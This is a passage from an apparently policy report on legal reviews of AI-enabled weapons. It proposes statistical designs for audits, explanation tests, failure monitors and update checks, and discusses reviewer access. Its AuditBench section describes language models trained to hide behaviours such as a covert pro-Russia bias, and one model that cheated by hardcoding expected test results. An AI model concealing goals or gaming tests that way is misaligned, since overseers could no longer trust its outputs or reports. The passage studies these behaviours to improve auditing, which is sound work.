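| How often does it err in the circumstances of use? | Error rates with upper bounds, where trials match use | Partly answered | Forecasts for conditions nobody has tried |
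| How does it malfunction? | Trials with deliberate faults | Partly answered | Faults nobody has thought of |
| Could someone have tampered with it? | Records of data and weights, and unreliable searches for triggers | Unanswered | A search with a known catch rate |
| How does it react to deception? | Trials against a team that plays the enemy | Partly answered | Tricks a real enemy will invent |
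| Does it signal its own failure? | Reports of broken hardware, and monitors tried in a few conditions | Unanswered for misidentification | Misses and false alarms in realistic use |
| What does an update change? | The same trials on both versions | Partly answered | A quick check with a known miss rate |

The gaps about triggers and tampering matter most legally. Commanders who don't know what sets off a munition cannot be sure they are directing it at a military objective, as Article 51(4) requires. Error rates in new conditions come next, because the proportionality estimate depends on them. Warnings affect the duty to cancel an unlawful attack, and update checks help keep a weapons review valid. The pass marks suggested below are policy choices, which a ministry should settle before it sees any results.

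### How often audits miss a fault

Developers could measure an audit's catch rate with the blind test suggested earlier, on a mix of sound models and models with planted faults. The study needs enough faulty models to measure a catch rate near 50 per cent to within 10 percentage points, at the usual 95 per cent confidence:

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

Testing another 96 sound models would allow researchers to estimate a false-alarm rate near 10 per cent to within 6 percentage points. The planted faults should include reliance on the ground, reliance on the viewing angle, and a painted mark that hides a vehicle. Some of these faults should be weak, like the cues that networks pick up by accident.

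A similar test already exists for language models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it rarely disclosed when questioned. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, which is close to what a reviewer might fear in case B. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

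With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which did not look inside the model, raised this to 58 per cent. It had a second language model write many varied openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. On the hardest models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat.

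The agent often failed to use good evidence. For example, one model cheated at programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder highlighted features for the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

A study for case A should therefore include auditors who work only from outputs. If they catch as many faults as those who look inside the model, the ministry has little reason to pay for the interpretability work. The study would also need to measure false alarms, which AuditBench does not do because all its models have a hidden behaviour.

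A study of image models may also need more than 96 faulty models. Four AuditBench models share each behaviour, so they are not fully independent. If the study had the same structure, and results within each group of four had a correlation of 0.2, the design effect of 1.6 would raise the number needed to about 154.

To set the pass mark, suppose again that a reviewer puts the chance of a fault at 20 per cent before the audit, and that audits raise false alarms on 10 per cent of sound models. For a clean audit to lower the chance of a fault to 5 per cent, auditors must catch at least 81 per cent of faults. To be reasonably sure that they meet that rate, they would have to find about 86 of 96 faults. At a catch rate of 58 per cent, the best in AuditBench, a clean audit would lower the chance only to about 10 per cent.

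The ministry should then repeat the study with images from the sensor the weapon will carry. With about 97 faulty models for each kind of image, researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 60 per cent on public photographs to 40 per cent on military images. Only the military result should count towards the pass mark. The images could stay secret if the ministry ran the auditors' software on its own computers and published the counts.

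### Whether an explanation holds in new conditions

An explanation that is true in the desert may be false in snow, because the network may respond to different features there. Researchers could test this by giving analysts the model, an explanation of how it recognises radars, and a description of a new condition, such as fog or an unfamiliar make of lorry. The analysts would forecast whether the false-match rate will exceed the approved limit, and testers would then run the trial. A second group would make the same forecasts from ordinary test results, without the explanation.

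The main measure is how many dangerous conditions the analysts fail to foresee. If they miss none out of 29, the study supports a miss rate below 10 per cent. They could avoid misses by calling every condition dangerous, so they should also have to identify at least half of the safe ones as safe and do better than the second group.

The study would be expensive. If half the conditions turned out to be dangerous and each needed 600 lorries, testers would need images of about 35,000 lorries. Most of the images would have to come from recordings or simulation, with real trials to check a sample.

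### Whether a monitor warns in time

For case A, testers could replay recorded flights with the monitor running and count the false matches it flagged at least seven seconds before impact. The operator in the earlier example needed that long to recognise a lorry and cancel the dive. A possible pass mark is missing at most 10 per cent of false matches and blocking attacks on at most 10 per cent of genuine radars.

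Testers may struggle to collect enough false matches. If the monitor missed three, they would need a total of 76 false matches to support the claim about misses. Ordinary lorries produce 2 false matches per 1,000, so testers would need about 38,000 lorries. Lorries with cranes would produce 76 false matches from only 950, but the result would apply only to lorries with cranes. A reviewer should therefore ask which kinds of false match the testers used.

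For case B, testers could plant a report that a family lives upstairs, then count how often the summary omits it and how often the monitor detects the omission. They should also count how often the staff act on the monitor's warning. These counts would begin to fill the gap about omissions left by the automation bias experiments.

### Checking what an update changed

Testers can shorten an update check by running the old and new versions on the same images and comparing the results image by image. Suppose the old model mistakes 5 of 1,000 lorries for radars and the new one mistakes 13. If testers used different lorries for each version, a gap that large would arise by chance about 10 per cent of the time. If they used the same lorries and found that the new model made 10 new mistakes and corrected 2 old ones, a split that uneven would arise by chance only about 4 per cent of the time.

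Researchers could measure how reliable the check is by preparing pairs of versions and giving some of the updates a fault that appears only in one condition, such as dust. Testers would have 24 hours per pair. The check would pass if they missed no more than 3 of 76 harmful updates and held back no more than one in ten harmless ones.

Such results could also help fill a gap in policy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that Directive 3000.09 does not define which model updates are "substantial" enough to need revalidation.

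### Programmes already under way

DARPA funds a programme called Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), which seeks mathematical guarantees of what a model can do and when. DARPA warns in *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* that a model's answers may change when someone rewords a question. Some teams develop theories that predict a model's behaviour, and a software company tests the predictions under a $3.7 million contract, according to Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

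Published AIQ work includes both theory, such as *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), and practical methods. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) predicts a language model's test score by comparing a few of its answers with those of models already tested, even if those models answered different questions. With one answer per task on a collection of 16 tasks, the method's average error was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 for simply scoring that answer. On a second collection, the errors were 0.14 and 0.29.

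This could help testers decide which of many versions to examine first. But an average error of 7 points is far too large for case A, where the false-match rate is 0.2 per cent for ordinary lorries and 8 per cent for lorries with cranes. The paper's proof also guarantees less than the programme's aim suggests. It shows that, with enough comparison models, the method does at least as well as an earlier one, but it gives no upper limit on how often a particular model will fail.

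A newer programme, AI Forge, is closer to the studies proposed here. DARPA developed it with the National Science Foundation and the government's AI standards centre. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out 15 research challenges, including explanations that let operators predict a model's behaviour, automatic intervention while a system is running, and "diff testing" between versions. It also warns that automated explanations can be fluent but untrue, and so encourage too much trust. These are still goals, as the programme has only just begun to choose projects.

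Each project could receive between $750,000 and $3 million for up to a year, according to Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026). That might pay for the audit study on recorded images, but probably not for flight trials. Under the terms, participants should share what they produce, preferably as open source, according to EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*.

One AI Forge challenge could make the legal problem harder. Its premise is that the benefits of systems that keep learning in use outweigh the risks, and its goal is to find ways to protect these systems from manipulation. But the ICRC's objection about "blind firing" applies most strongly to such systems.

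AuditBench came largely from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, so a company that sells models is also helping to set the standard for auditing them. However, AuditBench's models and software are public, so anyone can check the results.

Other researchers are working on rules. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose extra oversight for any system that needs AI to function and either helps select targets or advises on lethal force. This would probably cover both reference cases. They also propose shared validation standards, including thresholds for performance in changed conditions. A voluntary international forum would keep the standards up to date, and each government would test its own weapons without disclosing sensitive details.

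Some researchers would put real-world performance ahead of interpretability, which they consider poorly standardised. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) argues for regulating the classification algorithm rather than the outcomes. For a weapons review, performance is the better starting point, because the estimate of civilian harm needs an error rate. But a threshold for changed conditions protects civilians only from changes that someone thought to include.

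### Giving reviewers access

A reviewer cannot use any of these methods without access to the model. Trade secrets, liability and classification are obstacles, and Goussac and Liivoja add a shortage of technical expertise. Sari and Evans (2026) point out in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that suppliers have no legal duty to make products that comply with IHL, which is another reason to require access in the purchase contract.

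| Form of access | What reviewers can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own report | Whatever the supplier recorded | The supplier chooses the evidence |
| Questions through an interface | Error rates and altered inputs | No internals, and the model may change without notice |
| Government test platform | The same tests on competing models | Suppliers may learn to pass a fixed set of tests |
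| Secure room at the supplier | Weights and training data, for a limited time | The ministry may be unable to bring secret images |
| Independent auditor | Whatever the contract allows | The ministry sees conclusions but perhaps not the evidence |
| Ministry's own copy of the weights and training records | Everything, including reruns after an incident | Cost, risk of theft, and a need for expert staff |

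Britain's Defence AI Centre launched a pilot test platform, the AI Model Arena, in November 2025 to compare models against the defence ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that states also publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and test protocols. Suppliers could then design their systems from the start to provide the required evidence.

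Suppliers may have a commercial reason to cooperate. Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it* argues that a system with its legal evidence already assembled will reach customers sooner than an equally good one without it. But the supplier still decides what evidence to assemble, so the ministry has to be able to check it.

For case A, the ministry should ask for its own copy of the weights. Every munition it buys already contains them, so the supplier gives up little. For case B, the AuditBench results suggest that reviewers could do a good deal through an interface if it accepts raw text, which ordinary customer interfaces may not. They would also need a fixed version of the model and the training records, because the only team that failed in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game had neither the weights nor the training data.

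Outside researchers have less access than government reviewers. SIPRI (2017) describes one country where review records are unclassified but access to them is still limited. Goussac and Liivoja suggest that states could disclose when and how they review weapons, and against which standards, without revealing the result for any particular weapon. A ministry could publish the error rates of its audit methods on the same terms, so that outsiders could judge the methods.

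### What no interpretability result can settle

Even a perfect account of the model in case A would not determine how many false matches are acceptable. Sari and Evans explain that many rules of IHL are deliberately general so that they fit very different situations, and that states still disagree about what some of them require. Britain's JSP 936 gives commanders and suppliers little help with this, as its section on legal and ethical questions has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. Goussac and Liivoja add that national reviews cannot decide how much human involvement the law should require or which uses it should forbid, so states have to agree on these questions.

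Missing or wrong facts about civilians are a separate problem, which only better intelligence can fix. However well the staff understand the munition, their estimate of false matches will be wrong if they have miscounted the lorries. In case B, an analyst might discover that the assistant ignored a report about a family upstairs, but if nobody wrote that report, the analyst will find nothing wrong with the model.

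Time is also short, as it was at the start of the war against Iran. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous system may act faster than a commander can intervene, or where communications have failed. Faster tools could help, but commanders might use the time saved to attack more targets. AI Forge treats the ability to act faster than traditional human oversight allows as a requirement for national security systems. Commanders who want time to think may have to carry out fewer attacks.

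### Whether better explanations would legitimise bad weapons

Research on explanations could also do harm, by making it easier to approve weapons that armed forces should not use. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report the criticism that the American standard of "appropriate" human judgment can hide accountability behind vague assurances about a system's design, especially those from contractors. A convincing explanation would be a more persuasive assurance of the same kind. If the munition then struck a lorry, the state could blame the commander, who had supposedly understood the weapon.

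Funders have their own interest in approval. DARPA says on its *AI Forge* programme page that the research could speed up adoption by industry and federal agencies. Explanations also wouldn't satisfy people who think no machine should select human targets, because a weapon that reliably recognised soldiers and explained how it did so would still be doing what they want to ban.

The best argument for continuing the research is that armed forces already use AI-enabled weapons without waiting for explanations of how they work. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list weapons that several countries have deployed, including Russia's Lancet loitering munition, which reportedly has AI-based targeting. Stopping the research would probably leave such weapons in use with more undiscovered faults. The audit methods that help one weapon pass a review can also give reviewers grounds to reject another.

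This reply is convincing only if audits can lead to rejection. A ministry that sets the pass mark after seeing the results, or lets the supplier grade its own model, will mostly produce reasons to approve. Some prohibitions should also apply however good the explanation is. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions, even under human oversight, and would ban AI systems that give orders to soldiers. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would also apply no matter how well a supplier explained the weapon.
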